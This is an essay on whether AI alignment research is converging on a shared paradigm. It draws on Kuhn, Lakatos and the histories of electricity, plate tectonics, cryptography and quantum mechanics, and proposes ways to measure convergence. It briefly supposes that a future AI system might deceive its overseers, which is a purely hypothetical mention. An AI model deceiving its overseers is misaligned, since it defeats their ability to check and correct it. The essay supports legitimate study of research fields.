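# Is AI alignment research converging on a shared paradigm, and how could forecasts of convergence be checked?

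## What does it mean for a research field to share a paradigm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. People in the field have long called it "pre-paradigmatic", meaning roughly that they do not yet agree on which questions matter, how to study them or what a good answer would look like. Judging whether that is changing requires some idea of what agreement in a science consists of, which historians and philosophers have disputed since the 1960s.

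The term "alignment" covers several quite different kinds of work. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, the type of program behind today's leading AI systems, and what its internal activity represents. Scalable oversight consists of methods for judging AI work that people cannot easily check unaided. In one proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Alignment training acts on behaviour directly. For example, people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Testing and red-teaming look for misbehaviour from the outside, and red teams deliberately try to provoke it. Agent foundations is mathematical work on what agents, goals and beliefs are, largely independent of present AI systems.

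A theorem about idealised agents and a measurement taken inside a network are different kinds of evidence, and a researcher trained to work with one may not know how to interpret the other. The term "pre-paradigmatic" is meant to describe a field in this situation.

### Kuhn's account

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, popularised the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). One example he gives of a field without a paradigm is the study of light before Newton. Some writers thought light was particles given off by bodies, others thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others thought the medium interacted with something the eye sent out. Each school emphasised the phenomena its own theory explained best, and used ad hoc fixes for the rest or left them for later. Since no one could take a common body of belief for granted, each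 writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations and wrote as much for the rival schools as about nature. Kuhn had no doubt that these writers were scientists who made discoveries, but he thought their efforts added up to "something less than science".

In Kuhn's account, such a period usually ends with a concrete achievement that is impressive enough to draw people away from the competing schools but leaves them plenty to do, since it never explains everything. Kuhn later called a model solution like this an "exemplar", and a chain of problems from mechanics shows how one works. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, however steep, and he came to see the ball as like a pendulum with all its weight at one point. Christiaan Huygens then treated a real pendulum, whose weight is spread out, as a collection of Galileo's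 point pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water spurting from a tank by finding a way to see it as like Huygens's pendulum. One law covers all three cases: "Actual descent equals potential ascent." That sentence alone is nearly useless to anyone who has not worked the problems. Physicists learned what it meant by learning to see one situation as like another.

Work that extends an exemplar in this way is "normal science". Its practitioners assume that their puzzles have solutions, and they blame a failure on the scientist before they blame the theory. For sixty years after Newton's first attempt, calculations from his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the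 mathematics.

Some mismatches between theory and observation, which Kuhn calls anomalies, persist. Nineteenth-century physicists looked for signs of the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that they thought carried light, and found none. For decades they could explain this by supposing that moving bodies drag some ether along. But ether drag did not fit easily into Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, so once physicists accepted that theory, the old null results became hard to explain. Competing theories multiplied, and in 1905 Einstein published special relativity. Kuhn calls the replacement of one paradigm by another a revolution. The community drops one paradigm only when it has another to adopt, and the change alters which problems and solutions count as legitimate.

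In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn reduced the meanings of "paradigm" to two, after readers complained that there were too many and one sympathetic critic counted at least twenty-two uses. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a scientific community share. He renamed this the "disciplinary matrix" and included in it formal laws, preferred models and analogies, values such as accuracy and simplicity, and exemplars. In the narrow sense, which he thought was deeper, a paradigm is the exemplar alone. Scientists who share a disciplinary matrix can still reach different conclusions. Einstein and Bohr both valued consistency, but Einstein found an inconsistency in the early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected it to work itself out.

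Kuhn's postscript makes two further corrections that matter for alignment. First, he now held that the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms too. When the field matures, it gains a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and all but guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed. "Pre-paradigmatic" is therefore a slight misnomer, since each school of alignment research may already have its own paradigm. Second, he wrote that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners before it governs a subject, and that a typical group might have a hundred members. Interpretability researchers could therefore share a paradigm even if alignment researchers as a whole did not.

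### Lakatos's objection

Kuhn treats competition between schools as something a science outgrows, but the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it was the normal condition of science. In his 1968 paper *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos complained that on Kuhn's view criticism of the ruling theory is "anathema" except in rare moments of crisis. His own unit of analysis was the research programme, a series of theories built around a "hard core" of claims that its supporters decline to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around the core, which supporters adjust when a prediction fails. For example, if a planet strays from its predicted orbit, a Newtonian looks for another body pulling on it.

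This would excuse any amount of stubbornness without some way to tell good programmes from bad. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its successive theories predict new facts, which neither rival programmes nor common opinion gave reason to expect, and some of the predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict the return of a comet, and it came back when and where he had said. In a degenerating programme, the theories predict nothing new, or they predict wrongly and their supporters explain the failures afterwards.

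Lakatos's 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which he edited with Musgrave, gives an example from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements disagreed, but his followers blamed impure samples and worked on better methods of purification. Some chemists gave up, and in 1860 Jean Stas declared the theory to be without foundation, but others carried on. Half a century later Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that different pure elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction, so that only physical methods can separate them. Prout's idea then became a cornerstone of atomic theory. Lakatos admitted that he had tidied the history (Prout himself denied that there were any anomalies). Still, the episode shows that a research programme can continue for a century while other scientists reject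 it.

In this picture, coexisting programmes may conflict, and their coexistence may be temporary. Lakatos described how some new programmes begin as grafts on older ones with which they are inconsistent, as Bohr's model of the atom was a graft on Maxwell's physics. Once the new programme is strong enough, its champions try to replace the old one. Allan, in *Imre Lakatos*, would revise details of the theory but judges its description of science as a system of competing programmes substantially correct.

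If Lakatos is right, having several alignment agendas is not a sign of immaturity, and the question for each is whether it predicts things that its rivals do not. A practical weakness of this test is that degenerating programmes sometimes recover, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so any verdict on a young programme is provisional. Kuhn is the better guide to what convergence would look like, though Lakatos gives a reason not to assume that it would be an improvement.

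### Topics, methods and beliefs

"Convergence" can mean at least three things, and one can happen without the others. Topics converge when a growing share of a field's work goes to a few subjects. Methods converge when researchers come to use the same techniques and accept the same kinds of evidence. Beliefs converge when researchers' answers to the field's main questions become more similar.

Kuhn gives a historical example of each. The electrical experimenters of the early eighteenth century shared little beyond their topic. They mostly read one another's books, yet they held almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters, and they disagreed about which effects were fundamental. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century shared basic tools, including the laws of constant and multiple proportions, but disputed whether atoms exist. They also shared a broad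 subject, so the case separates methods from beliefs more cleanly than methods from topics. Physicists who study solids and physicists who study fields both accept the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but the two groups share only its elementary applications. They work on different problems and learn from different examples.

The same can happen in alignment. Two researchers might agree on the probability that a future AI system will deceive its overseers, but one might respond by proving theorems about agents and the other by inspecting neural networks. Or a hundred people might take up interpretability without agreeing on what would count as explaining a network.

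Agreement within a field doesn't show that its theory is right, even when the agreement is well founded. Newton taught that light consists of particles, and in the eighteenth century nearly everyone in optics agreed with him. Physicists later replaced his theory with a wave theory, and then replaced that with photons, which behave in some ways like waves and in some ways like particles. Aristarchus was right when he proposed in the third century BC that the earth goes round the sun, but he hadn't shown it, and astronomers ignored him. Kuhn says they had no good reason to do otherwise, since the earth-centred system was more reasonable given the evidence of the time.

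### "Pre-paradigmatic" among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers use the word more loosely than Kuhn did, and some have remarked that few who use it seem to have read him. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* uses the American Psychological Association's definition, which describes a science at a primitive stage, without consensus on the true nature of its subject or on how to approach it. The definition in *Pre-paradigmatic*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, allows for more agreement. Under it, researchers lack agreed concepts, theories and methods but broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. Such a field has converged on topics but not in the other two ways, much like the early electricians.

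The word can also sound insulting. A participant in the discussion *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* worried that people hear it and picture researchers who "just sit around being confused for years".

Others doubt that Kuhn's scheme fits alignment research at all. Alignment researchers want to build a powerful AI system that is safe, so they agree much more about the end than about the means, whereas physicists trying to understand nature could disagree about what counts as understanding. That makes the field resemble engineering, where several approaches to one problem can coexist indefinitely. Kuhn partly allowed for such fields. He linked the founding of specialist journals and societies to a field's first paradigm, but exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet an outside need. New alignment conferences and institutes are therefore weak evidence that the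 field has acquired a paradigm.

*Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research* (Berg, 2022) is a deliberate attempt to create a paradigm for research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Its framework first formalises the problem, then sets out, in order, the questions the field must answer to solve it.

One argument against settling on a single framework is that the field might wait decades for a usable theory if it organised itself around one abstract idea, such as agency, or might make rapid progress on the wrong problem if it fixed one definition now. The proposed alternative is a larger structure with room for several paradigms, in which some researchers work out what "AI systems" to expect, others work out what "well-behaved" should mean, and others look for solutions under stated answers to both questions. Critics reply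 that hardly anyone was demanding one paradigm for everybody. A related view is that the field should worry less about reaching a paradigm than about becoming able to adopt one, notice its failures and replace it.

Another group of researchers wants to build consensus on foundations deliberately, because they do not expect it to arise by itself. In most sciences, rival theories predict different results, and experiments gradually settle which is right. But alignment researchers care most about systems more capable than any yet built, and they cannot experiment on those. Optimists think alignment can proceed like an ordinary science, while pessimists think success with today's systems may reveal almost nothing about later ones. The two sides could therefore look at the same successful experiment and disagree about whether it solved anything. Those who want to build consensus propose that each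 group state its assumptions and invite others to challenge them. They seek agreement only on whether an agenda would help if it succeeded, not on which agenda is most likely to succeed. Sceptics fear that formal systems for rating research would reward whatever is popular.

### What would count as convergence

Forecasts that alignment research will converge, such as the researcher John Wentworth's, can be right in one sense of convergence and wrong in another, so checking them requires separate evidence for each sense.

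| Sense | Observations for convergence | Observations against |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Over several years, and under unchanged labels, a few subjects take a rising share of papers, projects and researchers | Shares stay level or spread out; new subjects keep appearing and keep their researchers |
| Methods | Groups with different agendas use the same techniques and tests, model new work on the same solved problems, and accept results that go against their own expectations | Groups dismiss one another's evidence as irrelevant; authors still have to defend their whole approach in each paper |
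| Beliefs | Repeated surveys with the same questions find answers moving closer together | Answers stay as far apart as before, or gather at opposite ends |

All of these are changes over time, so a single survey or a single year's papers can show how much agreement exists but not whether it is growing. The result also depends on who is counted. Kuhn conceded that his book had defined paradigms and communities in terms of each other, and he recommended identifying the community first, from conference attendance, exchanged drafts and citations. He also observed that when a paradigm wins, a few holdouts always remain and the profession stops reading them. If a count leaves them out, measured agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind.

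Money can similarly affect which topics researchers study. If a few large employers hire mainly for one kind of work, its share of papers will rise whether or not researchers find it persuasive. Signs of shared methods are harder to produce this way, and they are also closest to what Kuhn meant by an exemplar. The chemists did a good deal of normal science without agreeing about atoms. If researchers from several families of alignment work began teaching newcomers from the same solved problem, that would be better evidence of a shared paradigm than any rise in the number of papers on a subject.

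## How did other sciences come to agree?

Electricity in the eighteenth century, geology in the 1960s and cryptography since the late 1970s moved from competing approaches towards shared methods. Cryptography is the most similar to alignment because it is a branch of engineering whose practitioners have to plan for an adversary.

### Electricity and the Leyden jar

In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn groups the electrical experimenters of the early eighteenth century by which effects they considered basic. One group started from attraction and the charge that rubbing produces. They treated repulsion as a mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. A smaller group considered attraction and repulsion equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group started from conduction and described electricity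 as a fluid that runs through certain materials, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. These beliefs also affected what experimenters recorded. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical rather than electrical.

Kuhn writes that several theorists who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, and that the result was the Leyden jar. Ewald von Kleist in Germany and Pieter van Musschenbroek in Leiden invented it independently in 1745 and 1746. The standard form is a glass jar with metal foil on its inner and outer surfaces. After an experimenter charged the inner foil, anyone who touched both foils at once got a powerful shock.

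Benjamin Franklin tried to explain the Leyden jar almost from the start of his electrical research. He supposed that there is a single electrical fluid, that ordinary matter always contains some of it, and that rubbing only moves it from one body to another. In his theory, a body with too much fluid is positive and a body with too little is negative. Particles of the fluid repel one another, and ordinary matter attracts them. Fluid that builds up on the jar's inner foil cannot cross the glass, but its repulsion can, and this drives an equal amount of fluid out of the outer foil into the ground. Joining the two foils with a wire or an arm lets the surplus flow from the inner foil to the outer one, which discharges the jar.

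Franklin's theory explained attraction, conduction and most repulsion with the same few assumptions. Electricians adopted it even though it could not explain why two negative bodies repel each other. It attributed the repulsion between positive bodies to their surplus fluid, which repels itself, but negative bodies have no surplus fluid.

By 1759 electricians were arguing within Franklin's framework. That year Robert Symmer proposed two electrical fluids, one for each kind of charge, in place of Franklin's single fluid. Electricians disagreed about this for many years, but they soon decided that they couldn't tell the two versions apart by experiment, and both camps kept using the rest of the theory. The best-known holdout against Franklin's theory was Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century. Franklin wrote in his memoirs that Nollet lived to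 see himself "the last of his Sect", except for one pupil.

### Continental drift and plate tectonics

Nineteenth-century geologists mostly explained mountains by supposing that the earth shrinks as it cools. The historian Oreskes describes two versions in *Continental Drift*. Eduard Suess, in Austria, compared the earth to a drying apple whose skin wrinkles. He thought continents collapse to become sea floor and old sea floor becomes land. James Dwight Dana, in the United States, thought the continents and oceans formed early and stayed where they were.

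Both versions were in trouble by the early twentieth century. Geologists who mapped the Alps and the Appalachians found hundreds of miles of crumpled strata, more than any plausible shrinkage could produce. Gravity measurements showed that mountains float on denser material, so continents could not sink and become ocean floor. Physicists also discovered that radioactivity heats the earth from within.

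In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and then drifted apart. His evidence included the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, nearly identical sequences of rock in South Africa and Brazil, fossils found on both continents, and marks left by an old ice sheet in places as far apart as Argentina and India.

The usual explanation for the opposition to Wegener is that he had no mechanism for continental drift. The palaeontologist Gould gave this explanation in *The Validation of Continental Drift*, and the forces Wegener suggested were indeed much too weak. But Oreskes calls the explanation false. In her account, scientists debated possible mechanisms vigorously, and the British geologist Arthur Holmes found the one now accepted, slow convection currents in the earth's mantle that carry the continents along. Many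 geologists read him, but the opposition continued. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of the scholarly debate, the philosopher Rachel Laudan also argued against this explanation, because geologists still did not know what force moves the plates when they accepted plate tectonics.

According to Oreskes, American geologists were hostile to continental drift because of commitments they had made before they heard of Wegener. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have picked his answer first and looked for evidence afterwards. They used a model of floating continents that predicted gravity across the United States very precisely, and drift appeared to contradict it. They also interpreted the past by what they could see in the present, and drift implied that the present might be a poor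 guide. *On the origin of continents*, in Works in Progress, recounts how a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists seemed to settle the matter against drift in North America. One speaker complained that believing Wegener would mean forgetting seventy years of learning and starting again. In 1933 two American geologists explained the fossils shared between continents by land bridges that had risen from the sea and sunk back into it. The idea was popular, although the fossils were the only evidence for most of these bridges.

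New evidence came in the 1950s from magnetism in rocks. Lava records the direction of the earth's magnetic field as it cools, so old lava shows where the magnetic pole once lay. Keith Runcorn's group in England expected to show that the pole had wandered while the continents stayed put. But the polar path they worked out from European rocks differed consistently from the one for American rocks, and the difference disappeared if Europe and North America had once formed a single continent. This persuaded Runcorn that the continents had moved. Most geologists waited, because they knew too little about rock magnetism to judge the result.

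In 1960 Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Geophysicists had also learned that the earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews combined the two ideas in 1963. If both were right, rock forming at a ridge would record the current direction of the field and then move away on both sides, leaving parallel magnetic stripes that mirrored each other across the ridge. Lawrence Morley had the same idea at about the same time, but two journals rejected it. The United States Navy had been funding studies of the sea floor since the Second World War, so large amounts of magnetic data already existed.

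Walter Pitman, at the Lamont observatory in New York, found a magnetic profile across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge, Eltanin 19, with the predicted symmetry. It overwhelmed the audience at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union in April 1966, although one of Pitman's colleagues reportedly objected that it was too perfect. The stripes also gave a timetable of magnetic reversals, which matched timetables that scientists had worked out by two quite different methods. People who believed in fixed continents had no explanation for the match. In November, Lynn Sykes confirmed a separate prediction about how the sea floor slips along the faults between sections of ridge.

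Ursula Marvin, a geologist who wrote a history of continental drift, dates American scientists' conversion to the theory to a single winter. Most still believed in stable continents in 1966, but by the spring of 1967 the reaction against that view was "in full swing". However, a news item from April 1967, reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, described geologists as split, with some finding the evidence "formidable" and others not yet willing to call it proof. By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

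A few opponents remained. Arthur Meyerhoff, an American petroleum geologist, argued in a critique he co-wrote in 1971 that the theory would have ruled out both the formation of coal and widespread glaciation. Others thought that the earth was expanding, which could explain the Eltanin profile about as well as plate tectonics. According to the historian Homer LeGrand, the opponents lost because they were few, lacked authority and were inactive in the crucial years.

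There are few good numbers on geologists' opinions. Nitecki and colleagues surveyed how far geologists accepted the theory, but their survey was published in 1978, too late to record the shift in opinion except through people's memories of when they changed their minds. The sociologist John Stewart compiled the attitudes to drift that scientists expressed up to the 1950s and looked for correlations. Scientists who had published more were more hostile, while those who knew the rocks of the Southern Hemisphere or had trained outside the earth sciences were more favourable. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, published by NCSE, an American organisation that promotes science teaching, notes that few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere.

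Stewart thought that well-published scientists were protecting their investment in the old view, but he admitted that his figures could be explained in other ways. For example, experienced geologists might have known more objections to drift. His data also leave out everyone who never expressed an opinion, so they cannot be used to work out what percentage of the profession accepted it.

### Cryptography

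Unlike geologists, who were arguing about a fact, cryptographers first had to agree on what "secure" meant. For most of the subject's history, people considered a cipher good if it survived attempts to break it. In 1949, Claude Shannon gave a strict definition, under which an intercepted message reveals nothing about its contents. But meeting that definition requires a secret key at least as long as the message, which is impractical for most purposes.

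Cryptographers kept designing systems and breaking them after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching secret key can decrypt it. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a system based on the knapsack problem, where the task is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. No one knows a fast way to solve this problem in general. But the system used easy cases altered to look like hard ones, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a way to turn them back into easy ones.

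In 1979 Michael Rabin showed a better way to argue that an encryption system is safe. The public key in his system is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Reading the message means finding a number whose square leaves that remainder, and Rabin proved that anyone with a reliable method of finding such numbers could also factor N.

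In the proof, we pick a random number r, square it, divide by N, and give the remainder to the attacker's method. The remainder normally has four square roots, and it doesn't reveal which one we started with. So about half the time the method returns a root s that is neither r nor −r. The difference between r and s is then divisible by exactly one of the two secret primes. For example, if N is 77 and r is 10, the square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. Suppose the method returns 45, whose square, 2,025, also leaves 23. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so 77 factors into 7 times 11.

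Cryptographers call an argument like this a reduction. It proves that breaking the system is at least as hard as factoring, a problem mathematicians had already worked on for centuries. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the reduction does not prove that the system is unbreakable.

That left the question of what counts as a break. An attacker who cannot recover a whole message may still be able to tell whether it says "yes" or "no". Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali supplied a definition in 1982, which cryptographers now usually state as a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of them and hands over the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. Blind guessing works half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

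advantage = | probability of a correct guess − 1/2 |

The system is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible advantage. Any public-key system that always encrypts a message the same way, including Rabin's, fails this test because the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali therefore built randomness into encryption. They proved that winning the game against their system would require solving another problem that mathematicians believe is hard.

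Other designers copied the pattern of a game, an assumption and a reduction. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway adapted it to systems fast enough for everyday use. One of their designs, OAEP, became part of an industry standard in 1998, the year Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack on the standard's earlier method. But agreement was never complete, and designers of block ciphers, which encrypt most data in bulk, still rely mainly on a cipher's record of surviving attack. The US government chose its current standard cipher in 2000 after an open competition in which the entrants tried to break one another's designs.

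The best-known critics of security proofs, the mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes, came from inside the field. Koblitz had co-invented one of the main families of public-key systems. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they judged that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to security and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), they found a surprising amount of uncertainty about which definitions are right, and wrote that even elegant ones miss many types of attack. A later overview, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, lists side-channel attacks, which use physical clues such as how long a chip takes or how much power it draws, among the results of inadequate definitions.

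Rabin's system is a small example of the problem. His theorem is correct, but it covers only attackers who eavesdrop. The proof shows how to use any method of finding square roots to factor N, and the owner of the secret key can find square roots. So an attacker who can get the owner to decrypt messages the attacker chooses can follow the steps of the proof and recover the key.

Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the security proof for OAEP, seven years after the proof was published, though other cryptographers soon repaired it for the most important case. A proof can also rest on an assumption that turns out to be false. SIKE was a candidate in a US government competition for encryption that quantum computers could not break. Its designers had a reduction showing that breaking it was as hard as solving another problem, but that problem turned out to be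 easy. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied to an early version of the critique in 2006 that it misunderstood the purpose of theoretical work in cryptography. The two sides still disagree about how much a proof is worth in practice, but both accepted that Shoup had found a real gap, a kind of agreement the early electricians did not have.

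### What the cases have in common

The Leyden jar in electrical research and the Eltanin magnetic profile in geology each gave every school in the field the same result to explain. Alignment researchers can do something similar, since one group can release a model that misbehaves and others can study it. But such an experiment gives people who are pessimistic about later systems no reason to change their position.

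Geologists had a similar problem, because nobody could watch an ocean open over millions of years. Vine and Matthews got around it by working out what the movement must have left behind on the present sea floor. Alignment optimists and pessimists could likewise derive conflicting predictions about systems that already exist. If their theories differ only about future systems, no available experiment can settle the dispute, as was the case with Symmer's two fluids. Alignment researchers can't easily leave their question open as electricians could, because the safety of future systems depends on the answer.

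Scholars disagree about why the seafloor evidence persuaded people when earlier evidence had not. Larry and Rachel Laudan argue that scientists hold theories to different standards, and that a field agrees once a theory meets the strictest one, which they take to be correctly predicting something new. In an earlier paper, Oreskes put more weight on the type of evidence, because judging whether two coastlines or rock formations match depends partly on the observer, whereas magnetism can be measured. The Laudans' view implies that alignment researchers should make riskier predictions, while Oreskes's implies that they need better measurements. The timing fits both views, since the magnetic stripes were both a new prediction and a precise measurement.

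Rival cryptographers could compare their answers because they shared a definition of security. That definition covers every attacker with a given amount of computing power, including attackers nobody has imagined, so a similar one would appeal to alignment researchers worried about systems that do not exist yet. But the cryptographers' definition relies on a game that the attacker wins by guessing a coin toss, and alignment researchers have no comparably exact test for whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended. They also have no well-studied hard problem, like factoring, to which they could reduce their own. Narrower parts of the field may be more promising. A debate between two AI systems before a human judge already has players and rules, so researchers can at least state what it would mean for the dishonest side to win. Even a definition that researchers agree on can miss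 important attacks, as side channels showed in cryptography.

In all three fields, later researchers also had a solved problem to copy. In 1967 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker showed that geologists could treat the plates as rigid pieces rotating on a sphere, and Jason Morgan independently showed the same. Anyone with data on a plate boundary could then work out how the plates on either side were moving. Tanya Atwater, who applied the method to the western United States, remembered the night McKenzie and Parker explained it to her as "like an explosion inside", as unconnected facts began to fit together. The counterpart in alignment would be a worked result that a newcomer could apply to another model or kind of misbehaviour.

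### Why famous successes are a biased sample

Historians and philosophers write about Franklin and Wegener because their fields came to agree. Kuhn says that similar disagreements marked the study of heat before Joseph Black, chemistry before Boyle and Boerhaave, and historical geology before Hutton. He identifies each case by who ended the dispute, so his list could not include a field where nobody did. Kuhn called the road to consensus "extraordinarily arduous" and found it surprising that early disagreements ever largely disappear.

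Drama also affects which cases get studied. In *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology* (1981), the philosopher Ruse urged his colleagues to study plate tectonics partly because the episode is exciting and dramatic. A long dispute that ended because researchers lost interest would have been harder to recommend.

Studying only successes makes it hard to say what causes them. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011) uses three scientific revolutions, including plate tectonics, to illustrate conditions that its authors think a revolution requires. These include a central scientist who thinks stubbornly and is well connected to colleagues. But Meyerhoff was stubborn too, and Nollet was both stubborn and well connected. Without a count of stubborn, well-connected people who were wrong, we can't tell from these examples whether the traits improve anyone's chances.

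Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose that 100 fields are in dispute and 10 of them reach agreement within fifty years. Nine of those 10 had acquired a striking new instrument, so a historian of the successes would conclude that instruments matter a great deal. Now suppose that 45 of the 90 fields that stayed divided had acquired one as well. A forecaster looking at a field with a new instrument wants the proportion of such fields that agreed, which is

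9 / (9 + 45) = 1/6

or about 17%. That is better than the 10% for all fields, but far below the 90% that the success stories seem to suggest. If only nine of the divided fields had acquired a new instrument, the answer would be 50%. Histories of successes alone supply the first 9 and leave out the other number.

Estimates of how quickly fields reach agreement have the same weakness. Suppose a dispute begins in each of ten fields in the same year. Three are settled after 20, 40 and 60 years, and the other seven are still unsettled after a century. The settled disputes took 40 years on average, but the median time for all ten is more than 100 years.

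The starting point is also a matter of choice, and people usually choose it once they know how the story ended.

| Field | Time from an early starting point | Time from a late starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, to about 1760 | About 55 years, from Francis Hauksbee's experiments | About 15 years, from the Leyden jar |
| Geology, to 1967 | 55 years, from Wegener's proposal | 4 years, from Vine and Matthews's prediction |
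| Cryptography, to 1998 | 49 years, from Shannon's definition | 16 years, from Goldwasser and Micali's definition |

The end dates are rough too, since some geologists were unconvinced in 1967 and cryptographers still argue about proofs. Someone predicting that alignment will converge within five years can cite the four years in geology, while a sceptic can cite the 55. The early starting points are also biased by hindsight, because nobody in 1912 could have known that geologists would come to accept Wegener's idea.

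People also pick historical parallels to suit an argument. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics "holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change"* (2013) describes a commentary in which Oreskes compared the consensus on climate change with that on plate tectonics and stressed the "slow convergence of ideas and evidence" in geology. Someone with a neglected theory could use the same history to argue that a profession can be wrong for forty years.

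A fairer estimate would start from a list of fields described as divided at the time, for example in textbooks or review articles from 1950. Researchers would define agreement before looking at what happened, then follow every field on the list, including those that split up, died out or remain divided. For a forecast about alignment, they would need to count the years from a comparable stage in each field, such as when it had its first conferences and a few hundred researchers.

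## When does agreement fail to come, or come too early?

Physicists have shared the mathematics of quantum mechanics for a century and still disagree about what that mathematics describes. Critics of machine learning complain of the opposite, that researchers settled on one approach so firmly that work on the alternatives stagnated.

### Quantum mechanics

Physicists describe a particle with a wavefunction, a mathematical expression they use to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. Before a measurement, the wavefunction can be spread over many positions. Afterwards, the particle is in one place. Physicists agree on how to calculate the probabilities, but not on what happened to the particle.

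Under the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, a particle has no definite position until someone measures it. Epistemic interpretations treat the wavefunction as a summary of what an observer knows. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and a "pilot wave" steers them.

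In 2025 the journal Nature asked researchers which interpretation of quantum mechanics they favoured. It emailed more than 15,000 whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a centenary meeting on Heligoland. More than 1,100 replied. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Nature's report, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% an epistemic interpretation, 15% many-worlds and 7% Bohmian mechanics. Only 24% thought their favourite was correct, and the others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

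Even people who chose the same interpretation often meant different things by it. Among supporters of Copenhagen, 29% said the wavefunction represents something real, while 63% said it is only information about probabilities. Respondents who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum mechanics were the least likely to choose Copenhagen, at 20%. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) finds a range of views at every career stage, so retirements are unlikely to end the dispute. But fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, so physicists who don't care about the question may be missing.

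Copenhagen also came first in an earlier poll, reported in *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2013). In that poll, 33 of the participants at a 2011 conference in Austria answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Many-worlds got 18%, about the same as in Nature's survey, and nobody chose Bohmian mechanics. A third of respondents had never switched interpretation, and 58% thought personal philosophical prejudice plays a large role in the choice.

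Norsen and Nelson then gave the same questionnaire to people at a conference in Germany, and the ranking was reversed (*Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, 2013).

| Favourite interpretation | Austria, 2011 (33 people) | Germany, 2013 (76 people) | Nature, 2025 (over 1,100 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 42% | 4% | 36% |
| Information-based or epistemic | 24% | 5% | 17% |
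| Bohmian | 0% | 63% | 7% |

Norsen and Nelson concluded that such polls mostly reflect whom the organisers invited. Several organisers of the German conference were prominent supporters of Bohmian mechanics, whereas Zeilinger, who organised the Austrian one, defends a view descended from Copenhagen. Physicists had not changed their minds in the two years between the polls. Norsen and Nelson were equally doubtful about a 1997 poll in which 17% chose many-worlds, which the physicist Max Tegmark had called a "rather striking shift in opinion". Someone who polled an interpretability workshop one year and an agent foundations workshop the next could likewise report a striking shift among alignment researchers even if none of them had changed their minds.

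The dispute over how to interpret quantum mechanics has lasted because the interpretations broadly predict the same measurement results, so physicists can work without choosing between them. Renato Renner, who studies the foundations of the theory, told Nature that there would be no quantum computers if everyone were like him. Physicists have converged on methods but not on beliefs, to use the terms applied to alignment.

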